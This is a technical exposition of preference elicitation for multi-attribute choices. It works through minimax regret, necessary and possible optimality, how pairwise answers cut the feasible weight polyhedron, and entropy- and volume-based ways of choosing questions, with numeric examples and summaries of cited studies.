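B has the smallest maximum regret, 3. E comes second, although it can never be best, because its two middling scores keep it within 4 points of the best alternative. A and C come last, although each is best for three eighths of the possible values of w. Maximum regret depends only on the worst case, and someone who chooses A could be 8 points behind the best alternative.

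The analyst can drop the columns for alternatives that are never best, but not their rows. Under any given u, the person's loss is largest in comparison with the best alternative, which is potentially optimal by definition, so the columns for D and E never determine a maximum. But an alternative that is never best can still have the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the person has said only that she prefers B to A, so that w is at most 5/8. The maximum regrets are then 2 for C and D, 3 for B, 4 for E and 8 for A, so D ties with C for the lowest. The analyst can safely delete the rows of dominated alternatives, because a dominated alternative's maximum regret is never smaller than that of the alternative that dominates it.

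A standard criticism of minimax regret is that the ranking of two alternatives can depend on a third. If somebody else rents A before the person has answered any questions, the maximum regret of D falls from 6 to 3 while that of E stays at 4, so D and E swap places in the ranking although neither has changed. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this problem and that many people consider the rule too cautious. They reply that the probability of each utility function in U is often hard to specify, and that the expected loss can't exceed the maximum regret whatever the probabilities are. They also mention procurement clients who didn't want to "leave money on the table" and asked for a guarantee instead of favourable odds. The bound is therefore most useful to someone who would have to answer for a bad result.

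Nobody can fill in such a table for every possible rental car, so Boutilier and colleagues build a short list of threats, each consisting of a rival and a utility function. Their program finds the choice that does best against the threats on the list, then finds the rival and utility function that would make this choice look worst and adds them to the list. It repeats these steps until the new threat is no worse than those already there. This took seven threats and half a second for a problem with about 48 million possible houses, and 63 threats and 15 seconds for one with 62 billion possible cars.

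### Stopping at a tolerated regret

In the procedure of Boutilier and colleagues, the program recalculates minimax regret after every answer and stops when it falls to a tolerated level. Correct answers only remove functions from U, so no alternative's maximum regret can rise. If the analyst sets the tolerated level at zero, the program stops only when it finds a necessarily optimal alternative. When two alternatives are almost equally good, the analyst may need many questions to tell which is better, even though the person would lose little by taking the wrong one. If the analyst can ask only whether a single utility value is above or below some number, then in some problems no finite number of questions reduces minimax regret to zero.

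In the example, an analyst who tolerates a regret of 2 can stop after the person says she prefers B to A, and recommend C or D. C seems more sensible, since it may be the best alternative, while D is certain to be at least half a point worse than the best. One more question, about B and C, could reduce the regret to zero, but whether it is worth asking depends on what a point represents.

The strongest objection to the rule is that its recommendation can depend on how the weights are scaled. As Zilberstein and colleagues note, multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number doesn't change how she ranks anything. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 is a convention for choosing one of these multiples. The convention therefore doesn't affect whether an alternative is necessarily optimal, but it does affect the size of a positive regret. Suppose the analyst sets the second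 weight to 1 instead, which divides each utility function by 1 − w. With this scaling, after the answer "B rather than A", the maximum regret of C is 5⅓ instead of 2 and that of D is 4 instead of 2, while that of B is still 3. The rule now recommends B instead of C or D, although the person has given the same answer and U contains the same rankings.

A tolerated regret is useful only if it is measured in a meaningful unit. Boutilier and colleagues accept that judging how good a second-best choice is requires some information about the strength of preferences. They get this information by asking about gambles, and they also mention utilities that represent how much money a person would pay. Money seems the better unit for flats. If the second attribute is rent, setting its weight to 1 expresses every loss as an amount of rent, and the person can judge whether a possible loss of 20 euros a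 month justifies another question. This does not work if U still includes functions that give rent no weight, because under those functions no amount of money makes up for a loss on another attribute.

Another option is to express the loss as a share of the best alternative's value. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change this share, but adding a constant does. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, use a relative loss in a method where people say how many times better one alternative is than another. The method assumes that the answers contain random errors, so it can offer only probabilities. The program stops when the estimated chance of losing more than 5% is at most 10%, or when it reaches a cap on the number of questions. In simulations with 11 or 15 alternatives, it avoided 11–36% of the additional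 comparisons that the cap allowed. Between 28% and 70% of the runs stopped before the cap, and at most 9.5% of these had a loss above 5%. That figure rose to more than 17% when the answers were very noisy and the initial assumption about the noise was more optimistic, so an analyst who uses such a rule needs a realistic idea of how often people misjudge.

### Necessary and possible preference

*Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) applies the same distinction to pairs of alternatives. In its method, UTA-GMS, a is necessarily at least as good as b if u(a) ≥ u(b) for every u in U, and possibly at least as good if this holds for at least one u in U. The aim is to rank all the alternatives as far as the person's answers allow, not only to find the best one.

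The regret table determines both relations. Alternative a is necessarily at least as good as b when R(a, b) is zero or less, and possibly at least as good when R(b, a) is zero or more. An alternative is necessarily optimal when it is necessarily at least as good as every other. Potential optimality can't be defined through pairwise comparisons in this way, as the case of D showed.

The necessary relation is transitive, so the analyst can chain its comparisons together. The possible relation isn't transitive, since E is possibly at least as good as D, and D is possibly at least as good as B, but E is always worse than B. A necessary comparison can still be chained with a possible one. According to *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012), if a is necessarily at least as good as b, and b is possibly at least as good as c, then a is possibly at least as good as c.

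As answers arrive, the necessary relation gains pairs and the possible relation loses them, until the two may coincide. The choice can be settled long before then. The example has 20 ordered pairs of different alternatives. At the start, the necessary relation holds for one of them (B over E) and the possible relation for 19. After the person says that she prefers B to A and to C, the numbers are 4 and 18. The two relations still differ on many pairs, but the four necessary pairs are B over each of the other alternatives, so she can already choose B.

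UTA-GMS lets utility be any sum of curves, one for each score, that never fall as the score rises, not just a weighted sum of the scores. The person compares a few alternatives that she knows well, and U contains every such function that reproduces her comparisons. Although the curves can take infinitely many shapes, the analyst can still use linear programs, because to compare two alternatives he needs only the heights of the curves at their scores, at the scores of the alternatives that the person has compared, and at the ends of each scale.

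With this freedom, a few comparisons may not be enough to make any alternative necessarily optimal. Greco and colleagues describe a chief executive hiring a sales manager. The candidates have scores from 0 to 100 for sales management, international experience and human qualities. The executive has met four of them and says that Ferret and Frechet are equally good, Fourny is less good, and Fleichman is worse still. Another candidate, Petron, has 100 for human qualities, and nobody else has more than 88. A curve that rises steeply between 88 and 100 makes Petron the best candidate without contradicting anything the executive has said. A similar curve for sales management does the same for Varlot, who has 62 where nobody else has more than 35. So no candidate is necessarily optimal, and the executive can't change this without saying something that bears on Petron and Varlot.

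### How much people have to reveal

In *Elicitation Strategies for Soft Constraint Problems with Missing Preferences* (2010), Gelain, Pini and colleagues measured how much information a program needs to find a necessarily optimal alternative. They took the idea of possible and necessary optimality from research on who could still win a vote when some preferences are missing. In their problems, an alternative is a combination of several decisions. For example, a couple planning a honeymoon must choose a destination, a means of transport and a type of room. The couple rate single options and pairs of options from 0 to 1, but some ratings are missing. A trip's overall score is its lowest rating.

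A quick test for problems of this kind is to find the best trip twice, first with every missing rating set to 0 and then with every missing rating set to 1. If the best value is the same positive number both times, the best trip from the first calculation is necessarily optimal, because it doesn't depend on any missing rating and no other trip can have a higher value. For the honeymoon, the best values are 0.2 and 0.7, so the program has to ask for more ratings.

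The researchers generated 100 random problems for each setting, typically with ten decisions and five options for each, and varied the share of missing ratings and the number of pairs that mattered. They compared 16 algorithms with a baseline that asked for missing ratings at random and needed nearly all of them. The best algorithm that searched without the user's help never asked for more than about 10%. It put together a complete trip and asked only for the lowest of its missing ratings. Another, which let the user suggest the next option to try, asked for less than 5%.

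These percentages understate the work involved. To name the lowest of six ratings, a person has to think about all six, even though she reports only one. Gelain and colleagues therefore also counted the missing ratings that the user had to consider, which they call user effort. For the algorithm that asked for about 10%, user effort was below 30% when 60% of the ratings were missing, but it reached 60% when all of them were. (The paper's conclusion gives 30% as the maximum, which doesn't fit this result.)

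The savings were much smaller when the value of an alternative was a sum of costs. A single low rating rules out a trip that is only as good as its worst feature, but low costs elsewhere can offset one high cost. With all costs missing, the algorithm that asked for the fewest still needed about 30% of them, and the user had to consider almost all. The best one that searched without help asked for just under half, with a user effort of about 70%. Flats with additive utilities are more like these problems than like the honeymoon. But Gelain and colleagues' programs learn one number at a time, and learning one cost gives them no information about the others. When an analyst asks someone to compare two flats, her answer restricts the weights, so he can also learn something about flats that she has never seen.

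## How each answer cuts the feasible polyhedron

The analyst can learn about other flats from a comparison of two, because the same weights apply to all of them. The answer "a is at least as good as b" is a linear inequality in the weights, and its coefficients are the differences between the two flats' scores. The weights that make a and b equally good form a boundary, which is a point if one weight is free to vary, a line if two are, and a plane if three are. The boundary separates two half-spaces, one where a is better and one where b is. The analyst keeps the part of the feasible polyhedron that lies on a's side.

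In the five-alternative example, the answer "B over A" shrinks the utility set from w ∈ [0, 1] to [0, 5/8]. The answer "B over C" then shrinks it to [3/8, 5/8], where B is necessarily optimal.

### Questions about alternatives that can't be best

Asking the person to compare D (4, 8) with E (6, 6) eliminates another alternative whichever they prefer, even though neither D nor E can be the best. Their scores differ by (−2, 2), so preferring D means −2w + 2(1 − w) ≥ 0, or w ≤ 1/2. This rules out A, which is best only when w is at least 5/8. If the person prefers E instead, w is at least 1/2, which rules out C, because C is best only when w is at most 3/8.

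We can also see this without calculating w. Someone who prefers D to E gains by giving up two points on the first attribute for two on the second, and with a weighted sum she gains wherever she starts. Four such exchanges lead from A (10, 2) to C (2, 10), so she must prefer C to A. *Incremental Constraint-Based Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Functions* (Le and Haddawy, 1998) turns this reasoning into a general test. Its program forms the solid that contains all the alternatives and their mixtures. If the exchange the person has just approved leads from a corner into the solid or along its surface, the alternative at that corner can't be best, because one of its neighbours is better.

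Where an answer cuts the polyhedron depends only on the direction of the exchange. All six pairs that don't include B have the same boundary, w = 1/2, so the analyst can pick whichever of them the person finds easiest to judge, or invent two flats with the right differences. Ha and Haddawy's reason for asking about whole alternatives is that most people can say which of two films they preferred, but few could say how much they care about the costume designer.

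### Ties, margins and direct statements

If the person says that D and E are equally good, the inequality becomes an equation, 2 − 4w = 0, so w is exactly 1/2 and B is the best alternative. An equation always reduces the dimension of the polyhedron, for example from an interval to a point or from a polygon to a line segment. This is a lot to conclude from an answer that may only mean "about the same", so the analyst can instead require the two utilities to lie within some tolerance of each other. With a tolerance of half a point, 2 − 4w is between −1/2 and 1/2, so w is between 3/8 and 5/8, and B is still necessarily optimal.

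Strict preference needs a different adjustment, because linear programs can't use the condition u(a) > u(b) directly. The best value may lie on the boundary that the condition excludes, so the usual solution is to require u(a) − u(b) ≥ ε, where ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.1, the answers "B over A" and "B over C" confine w to the interval from 0.3875 to 0.6125. A and C can then no longer tie with B at the ends, so B is the only potentially optimal alternative. But too large a margin can exclude the person's actual utility function from U. If her w is 0.62, for example, she prefers B to A by only 0.04 points, which doesn't meet a margin of 0.1. To check only whether several strict preferences are compatible, the analyst can treat ε as another unknown and maximise it. The preferences are compatible if the maximum is positive.

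*A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty* (White, Sage and Dozono, 1984) presented ISMAUT, which combines comparisons of alternatives with more direct statements. Toffano sorts its inputs into statements about weights, statements about the values of scores on a single attribute, and comparisons of whole alternatives. In the example, "the first weight is at least as large as the second" means w ≥ 1 − w, or w ≥ 1/2, and "E over D" gives the same constraint. The comparison is probably the safer way to learn this, since people tend to misjudge weights when asked about importance. Statements about scores are harder to combine with the others, because testing for dominance becomes a quadratic problem when weights and scores are both unknown. Later versions of ISMAUT therefore treat the scores as known.

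Sage and White (1984), in *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support*, describe a related program called ARIADNE. It accepted ranges for a weight, such as 0.2 to 0.4, and statements such as "this weight is at least twice that one". A person could also rank a few alternatives as wholes, and a linear program then calculated which weights fitted that ranking. Sage and White didn't want to force people to give more precise numbers than they thought appropriate. *Preference Programming* adds that people who have to be more specific than they feel confident about may distrust the result.

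Some statements don't correspond to a single half-space. Suppose the person says she would rather choose between A and C later than take B now. If she knows her own weights, this means that A or C is at least as good as B, so w is either at most 3/8 or at least 5/8. This splits the utility set in two, and the analyst has to run the linear programs on each piece. Sage and White encountered this problem in decision trees, where people compare actions that leave further choices open.

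### What an answer can change

Suppose an answer shrinks U to a smaller set U′. If a is best under some function in U′, that function was already in U, so a was already potentially optimal. The potentially optimal set can therefore only lose members. If a is best under every function in U, it is also best under every function in U′, so the necessarily optimal set can only gain members. Once an alternative has dropped out, the analyst never needs to test it again, provided that the list of alternatives stays the same and the person doesn't take back an answer. (If her answers contradict each other, U′ may be empty, and every alternative then counts as necessarily optimal for want of a counterexample.)

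A paper by White, Dozono and Scherer, reprinted in Sage and White's report, follows this process in a choice among four alternatives for treating young drug users. The weights were known, but the utilities on the six attributes were only ranked from worse to better. This was enough to show that alternative 3 dominated alternatives 1 and 4. After the researchers filled in three exact utilities, alternative 3 also dominated alternative 2. How soon an alternative drops out depends on the dominance test as well as on the answers. An earlier procedure needed five exact utilities to reach the same conclusion, because its conditions were sufficient for dominance but not necessary.

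An answer cuts nothing from U if it follows from what the analyst already knows. If u(a) ≥ u(b) for every u in U, which happens when R(a, b) is zero or less, the half-space for "a over b" contains all of U. A comparison of a and b can be informative only if R(a, b) or R(b, a) is positive, and both possible answers are informative only if both regrets are positive. In the example, R(B, E) is −1, so a person who answers consistently will prefer B to E, and the analyst doesn't need to ask. Sage and White give a similar case, in which the person prefers an option with scores (5, 7, 3.6) to one with scores (5, 5, 1). Nobody with non-negative weights could prefer the second option, so her statement doesn't narrow down the weights.

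An answer may also remove weights without removing any alternatives. "B over D" means w ≥ 1/4, which still leaves A, B and C potentially optimal. The opposite answer, "D over B", would have meant w ≤ 1/4 and left only C.

### A triangle of weights

With three attributes, two weights are free to vary, and the third is whatever remains. If w₁ is plotted horizontally and w₂ vertically, the possible weights fill a right-angled triangle. The third attribute has all the weight at the lower left corner, the first at the lower right, and the second at the top.

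One decision in Sage and White's main worked example has four alternatives, here named F (7, 7, 7), G (5, 5, 9), H (3, 7, 10) and J (8, 1, 6). Each is the only best alternative for some weights. The person prefers F to J, G to H, and G to J. After replacing w₃ with 1 − w₁ − w₂, the analyst gets

F over J: w₂ ≥ 0.4w₁ − 0.2

G over H: w₂ ≤ 3w₁ − 1

G over J: w₂ ≥ 6w₁ − 3.

"F over J" cuts off a small piece at the lower right of the triangle, along a line from (1/2, 0) on the bottom side to (6/7, 1/7) on the sloping side. "G over H" removes everything to the left of a line from (1/3, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), including the top and lower left corners. "G over J" then removes everything to the right of a line from (1/2, 0) to (4/7, 3/7), leaving a narrow four-sided figure that leans to the right. The boundary for "F over J" touches this figure only at (1/2, 0), so that answer would have cut nothing if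 the person had given it last.

The table gives the utility of each alternative at the four corners of this figure, rounded to two decimals.

| Weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) | F | G | H | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 7 | 7.67 | 7.67 | 6.67 |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 7 |
| (4/7, 3/7, 0) | 7 | 5 | 4.71 | 5 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |

H and J can now do no better than tie for best, and each does so at only one corner. The remaining question is whether the person prefers F or G. The boundary between them is the line w₁ + w₂ = 1/2, which crosses the figure from (1/2, 0) to a new corner, (3/8, 1/8). If she prefers F, the corner at (1/3, 0) disappears. If she prefers G, the two upper corners disappear. At the new corner, F, G and H all have a utility of 7, so whichever of F and G she prefers is best at every remaining corner. The answer "G over J" removed some weights, but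 the other three answers settle the choice without it.

### Checking the corners

An alternative that is best at every corner of the polyhedron is best everywhere in it. For any two alternatives a and b, the difference u(a) − u(b) is linear in the weights. Every point of a bounded polyhedron is a weighted average of its corners, so the difference at that point is the same weighted average of the differences at the corners. If a is at least as good as b at every corner, it is therefore at least as good everywhere. For the same reason, as Toffano notes, an alternative's maximum regret always occurs at a corner. Before the person has compared F and G, checking the corners gives a maximum regret of 0.67 for F and 2 for G.

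With three attributes, the polyhedron is a flat figure, and the analyst can check its corners by hand. A cut removes at least one corner and adds a new one wherever its boundary crosses an edge. In a flat figure, the boundary crosses at most two edges, so the number of corners rises by at most one. With more attributes, it can cross many edges at once. If there are 10 attributes and the person says that each weight is between 0.05 and 0.15, the polyhedron has 252 corners, each with five weights at their upper limits and five at their lower limits. With 20 attributes and limits of 0.025 and 0.075, it has 184,756. If the person instead ranks the 20 weights from largest to smallest, it has only 20 corners: all the weight on the top attribute, an equal split between the top two, and so on down to an equal split among all 20.

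Ha and Haddawy used a version of the corner test for the multilinear form, which has a coefficient for every combination of attributes. They didn't require the coefficients to add up to a fixed number, so if one list of coefficients fits the answers, any positive multiple of it does too. The feasible polyhedron is then a cone with its tip at zero, and the program checks the rays along its edges instead of corners. The number of steps needed to find these rays is bounded by a power of the number of constraints, which rises from the third power for three attributes to the 127th for eight. Ha and Haddawy argued that a person's time matters more than a computer's and that practical problems seldom have more than eight attributes, but the bound for eight gives little assurance that the computation will be fast enough. A linear program that minimises u(a) − u(b) gives the same result without listing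 any rays or corners.

They also made each answer more productive by letting people add "all else being equal". Suppose each flat either has or lacks a balcony, a parking space and a lift. Someone says that she would rather have a balcony and no parking space than the reverse, all else being equal. This gives one inequality for flats with a lift and another for flats without. In Ha and Haddawy's example, which has the same structure, the program could conclude that she prefers a flat with a balcony and a lift to the following gamble:

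- a 50% chance of a flat with parking and a lift
- a 30% chance of a flat with only a balcony
- a 20% chance of a flat with only parking.

The difference in expected utility is the sum of three positive terms: half the value she gains from a balcony when there is a lift, a fifth of the value she gains from a balcony when there isn't, and half the value she gains from a lift when there is a balcony. Ha and Haddawy showed that a preference follows from the answers exactly when the analyst can derive it by adding non-negative multiples of the inequalities he already has.

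### Unknown utility curves

The analyst may not know how a person's utility depends on a single attribute, such as money. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) approximates the unknown curve by straight pieces that meet at chosen amounts, called breakpoints. For amounts from 0 to 100 euros, the breakpoints could be 0, 30, 60 and 100, with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The unknowns are then v₁, v₂ and v₃, the increases in utility over the three pieces. They add up to 1, and none is negative if more money is never worse, so their possible values form the same kind of triangle as those of three weights.

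Suppose the person can have 45 euros for certain or toss a coin for 100 euros or nothing. The toss has an expected utility of 1/2. Since 45 is halfway between 30 and 60, its utility is v₁ + v₂/2. If she takes the 45 euros, then v₁ + v₂/2 ≥ 1/2, which is the same as v₁ ≥ v₃. If the analyst instead uses the utilities at the breakpoints as unknowns, the same answer becomes u(30) + u(60) ≥ 1, which is also linear.

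This inequality is exact only if the curve is straight between 30 and 60. If the person's utilities for 30, 45 and 60 euros are 0.3, 0.55 and 0.65, she will take the 45 euros, but u(30) + u(60) is only 0.95. The cut would exclude her actual values although she answered correctly. To reduce such errors, Zhang and colleagues add amounts from their questions as new breakpoints. With a breakpoint at 45, her answer becomes u(45) ≥ 1/2, which is true, but the analyst has one more unknown.

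### How many alternatives a cut removes

Le and Haddawy argued that an analyst who can choose which pairs to compare needs at most log₂ n questions (rounded up) to find the best of n alternatives, because some question always eliminates about half of those that remain. For 300 alternatives, that would be at most nine questions. They are right when only one weight is free. The alternatives that can be best then occupy neighbouring intervals, as C, B and A do, and comparing the middle two cuts the range of weights exactly where their intervals meet.

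With more attributes, the claim is false. Suppose each of eight flats scores 1 on a different attribute and 0 on the other seven. Each flat's utility is then the weight of its attribute, and comparing two flats shows only which weight is larger. The analyst can rule out a flat only after it loses a comparison, so finding the best one takes seven questions instead of three.

In Le and Haddawy's own tests, with three attributes, their program also needed many more than log₂ n questions: 24 for 100 candidates, 32 for 200 and 36 for 300. A rival method needed about 37, 96 and 107 when the only assumption was that the utility function rises with each score. When the function was also concave, the best rival methods needed only 11 to 17. However, their questions could include any imaginable alternative, whereas Le and Haddawy's program compared only actual candidates.

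In a run with 300 candidates, their program discarded 237 before asking any questions, because these lay inside the solid formed by the others. Comparing each of the remaining 63 with the current favourite would have taken 62 questions. The main test took 36, which suggests that the cuts saved about 26 more questions, far fewer than the 237 saved by discarding candidates at the start.

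## Scoring questions by what their answers would settle

An analyst can estimate a question's value before asking it. For each possible answer, he cuts the utility set U to what that answer would allow and measures the uncertainty that would remain. He combines these measurements into one score for the question, then asks the question with the best score. This is one-step lookahead, which decision analysts also call myopic because it ignores what later questions could add.

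To average over the answers, the analyst has to know how likely each one is, so he needs a probability distribution over U. A common choice is to treat all weights in the feasible polyhedron as equally likely. In the five-alternative example, w is then uniform on [0, 1], and an alternative's chance of being best is the length of the interval where its line is highest. This is 3/8 for A, 1/4 for B and 3/8 for C.

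### Volume, count and entropy

The oldest measure of what is left is the volume of the polyhedron, which is simply a length when only one weight is free. Another is the number of alternatives that are still potentially optimal. The third is the entropy of the best alternative's identity. If p_a is the chance that a is best, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_a log₂ p_a,

where the sum runs over all alternatives with a positive chance. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The entropy is zero when one alternative is certain to be best, and for the chances 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8 it is 1.56 bits.

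Suppose the analyst asks "A or C?" The two are equally good at w = 1/2. If the person prefers A, w is between 1/2 and 1, so A is best with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, an entropy of 0.81 bits. The answer "C" leaves the same entropy, so either answer reduces the entropy by 0.75 bits. If the analyst instead asks "A or B?", the two are equally good at w = 5/8. The person prefers A with probability 3/8, and that answer settles the choice. Otherwise C is best with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5, which leaves 0.97 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 5/8 of that, or 0.61 bits, so this question reduces the entropy by 0.95 bits on average.

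The table gives the scores for all ten pairs, counting only strictly potentially optimal alternatives so that ties at the ends of an interval don't matter.

| Question | Cut at w = | Expected length left | Expected number of candidates left | Bits gained about w | Bits gained about the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C? (or any other pair without B) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
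| A or B? | 5/8 | 0.53 | 1.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B or C? | 3/8 | 0.53 | 1.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B or D? | 1/4 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| B or E? | no cut | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

"A or C?" is the best question for learning w, while "A or B?" and "B or C?" are the best for choosing an alternative. The answer to "A or C?" gives a full bit of information about w. But if B is the best alternative, which has a probability of 1/4, the answer only shows which half of B's interval contains w, and this doesn't affect the choice. On average, then, a quarter of a bit doesn't help with the choice. "A or B?" gives slightly less information about w, but all of it helps with the choice.

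An analyst who starts with "A or B?" needs one question with probability 3/8 and two otherwise, or 1.63 on average. If he starts with "A or C?", he always needs two. A program that kept halving the interval would need 2.5 on average, because after cutting at 1/2 and then at 1/4 or 3/4, it would need a third question half the time to separate B from its neighbour. However, its final estimate of w would be much more precise.

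*Entropy-optimal weight constraint elicitation with additive multi-attribute utility models* (van Valkenhoef and Tervonen, 2016) compares questions about whole alternatives by their expected information gain and gives a procedure for finding a near-optimal one. If the person makes no mistakes, the expected information gain about the weights equals the entropy of the answer. This is largest when both answers are equally likely, which is why so many methods try to cut the polyhedron in half.

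### What the scores depend on

Instead of using probabilities over U, the analyst could also treat the two answers as equally likely, or consider only the worse one. These shortcuts can change the ranking of the questions. "B or D?" leaves one candidate if the person prefers D and three if she prefers B. With equal chances the average is 2, the same as for "A or C?", although she is three times as likely to prefer B. In the worst case, "A or B?" and "A or C?" both leave two candidates, so an analyst who considers only the worse answer would rank them equally.

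If the person may also answer "equally good", the analyst must average over three cases. In *Efficient pairwise preference elicitation allowing for indifference* (2017), the person can give this answer whenever the two alternatives differ in value by less than a personal threshold. This can be the most useful of the three answers. For example, with a threshold of half a point, "A and C are equally good" implies that w is between 0.47 and 0.53, so B is certain to be the best alternative.

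Treating all weights as equally likely is a convention. Zilberstein and colleagues describe weights in two ways, as numbers that add up to 1 or as an arrow of length 1. If all directions of the arrow are equally likely, B's chance of being best is 31% instead of 25%. "A or B?" still gains more than "A or C?", but if the gains were closer, the convention could determine which question the analyst asks. The convention doesn't affect which alternatives remain after a given answer, so a worst-case count of those alternatives avoids the problem.

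The count has a different weakness because it gives an alternative that is best in only a tiny part of the polyhedron the same weight as one that is best in half of it. An analyst who minimises the count may therefore use questions to rule out very unlikely candidates, even though removing such a candidate hardly changes the entropy.

Computing time matters too, since the person is waiting for the next question. Suppose there are 200 flats, which form 19,900 pairs, and 20 of the flats are still potentially optimal. To find the expected count for each pair, the analyst has to test the 20 candidates under two imagined answers, so he must solve 796,000 linear programs to choose one question. If he considers only pairs of candidates, there are 190 pairs and 7,600 programs, but he misses questions like "D or E?", which may be easier to answer.

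Entropy takes less computation to estimate. The analyst draws 1,000 weight vectors at random from the polyhedron and notes the best alternative under each. For any question, he then sorts the same vectors by the answer they imply and counts how often each alternative is best in each group, which requires no linear programs. This is accurate enough for picking a question but not for deciding when to stop. An alternative that is best under one weight vector in a thousand has a 37% chance of not being best under any of the sampled vectors, whereas the test for necessary optimality would find it.

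### Cutting through the middle of the polyhedron

The best-known way of choosing questions by volume comes from market research, where firms want to know how customers weigh the features of a product. Olivier Toubia, John Hauser and Duncan Simester published it in 2004. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, describe its steps:

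1. Find the analytic centre of the polyhedron, which is the point where the product of the distances to all the boundaries is largest.
2. Draw an ellipsoid around this centre that encloses the polyhedron, and find the two points where its longest axis leaves the polyhedron.
3. Take each of these points as the weights of an imaginary customer, and design the product that this customer would like best, subject to a cap on what the product is worth at the central weights.

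If both products reach the cap, a customer with the central weights finds them equally good, so the cut passes through the centre. It also runs roughly across the longest axis, because the two products suit customers at its opposite ends. The aim is to leave two pieces of similar size, both more compact than the original.

The analytic centre depends on the list of inequalities as well as on the shape they enclose. For the interval from 1/2 to 1, it is the midpoint, 0.75, if the program keeps only w ≥ 1/2 and w ≤ 1. If the program also keeps the original w ≥ 0, which no longer excludes anything, the centre moves to 0.79. A program should therefore delete inequalities that later answers have made redundant.

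The method works well in practice, but according to Wei and colleagues it isn't guaranteed to shrink the polyhedron to a point. They give two reasons. The program doesn't control the angle between successive cuts, so several cuts in a row may be almost parallel and leave the polyhedron long and thin. The ellipsoid around the analytic centre also isn't designed to limit the distance to the farthest remaining weights.

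Their own method reverses the order: it fixes the cuts first and then constructs questions that produce them. If d weights are free, the program finds the smallest ball that contains the polyhedron and makes d cuts through the ball's centre, all at right angles to one another. The cuts divide the ball into 2^d equal pieces, and the person's d answers show which piece contains her weights. Each piece fits into a new ball whose radius is √(1 − 1/d) times the old one. After k rounds, no two remaining weight vectors are further apart than

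2r₀(1 − 1/d)^(k/2),

where r₀ is the radius of the first ball.

This guarantee weakens quickly as attributes are added. With three attributes, two weights are free, and each round of two questions reduces the radius by 29%. With eight attributes, a round takes seven questions and reduces the radius by only 7%. To be sure of an error of at most 0.1 in the weights, the analyst would need up to 16 questions with three attributes and up to 266 with eight, which is more than anyone would answer about flats. These are worst cases, and most interviews should need fewer questions.

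In tests by Wei and colleagues, the new method was about as fast as the old one for weighted sums. They also constructed a very long, thin polyhedron for an unknown utility curve. The old method's first four cuts there were almost parallel, but the two methods did not differ significantly after 12 questions. In another test, 100 simulated customers each answered up to 30 questions about wireless headsets that differed in price, battery life, comfort and noise cancellation. The new method generally reduced the uncertainty more steadily, and it was more reliable at identifying whether customers liked or disliked more of a feature. All the simulated customers answered without error, as the guarantee requires.

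In both methods, the questions are about hypothetical products. In one illustration by Wei and colleagues, the first question compares a product with scores (0, 0.7, 0.08) to one with scores (0.7, 0, 0). A manufacturer can learn from the answer because it is still deciding what to make. But someone choosing among five flats would be answering questions about flats that don't exist, and some of her answers would improve the estimate of her weights without helping her choose.

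### Splitting the range of an unknown curve

Halving also works for an unknown utility curve. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, look for the amount of money whose utility is most uncertain. The program then asks the person to choose between that amount for certain and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes, with the probability set so that either answer halves the uncertainty about that amount's utility.

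Suppose utility rises from 0 at 0 euros to 1 at 100 euros, each extra euro adds no more than the one before, and no euro adds more than 0.02. The utility of 50 euros, u(50), is then between 0.5 and 1, the widest range of any amount. The analyst asks whether the person would rather have 50 euros or a 75% chance of 100 euros. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.75, so her answer shows whether u(50) is above or below the middle of its range. If she takes the gamble, u(50) is between 0.5 and 0.75. The widest ranges are now those for about 33 and 67 euros, each about 0.33 wide. The analyst could next offer 33 euros against a 50% chance of 100 euros.

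Earlier methods picked the certain amount at random, so they often asked about parts of the curve that were already well known. Chen and colleagues proved that, under moderate conditions, their questions eventually reduce the set of possible curves to the true one. The widest range is hard to find because the width can have several peaks, as it does here after the first answer, so the program uses linear programs to search each stretch between earlier questions separately. In simulations, it reduced the uncertainty much faster than two random methods and a polyhedral one. It also did better in a simulated robo-advisor, a program that chooses investments for its users.

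Learning even one curve can take many questions if little is known about its shape. Wei and colleagues tested their method on a curve that rises steeply and then flattens out, without telling the program that it flattens. They measured the error as the largest area between the true curve and any curve still consistent with the answers. With amounts from 0 to 4 and utilities from 0 to 1, the whole diagram has an area of 4. The program needed 54 questions to get the error below 0.1 with one set of starting breakpoints and 80 with another. The better set left a wide gap where the curve was steep, so the program divided that part first.

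### Learning weights for heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues had a good reason to learn the weights themselves, since they did not yet have a list of the policies to be compared. They showed that the task can be impractical without some assumption about the form of utility. If we know only that more of each good thing is never worse, finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If utility is a weighted sum, the minimum grows only in proportion to d log(1/ε), where d is here the number of attributes and ε is the permitted error.

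Their program works in two phases. The first makes cuts through the analytic centre. This shrinks the polyhedron quickly, but nobody can say in advance how many questions it will take to reach a given accuracy. The program can only measure the remaining polyhedron afterwards. The second phase, which adapts a method by Cohen-Addad and colleagues called iterative sieving, does have such a bound: the expected number of questions grows no faster than

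d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)).

Sieving works with a finite set of imaginary outcomes instead of a polyhedron. The person's comparisons rank a small sample of them, and the program uses this ranking to remove other outcomes that can't be her favourite, then takes a new sample. Each outcome is an arrow of length 1, and under a weighted sum the best such arrow points in the same direction as the weights. Finding the best outcome in this set is therefore the same task as learning the weights. Finding her favourite on a list of five flats wouldn't determine the weights, because many different weights have the same favourite.

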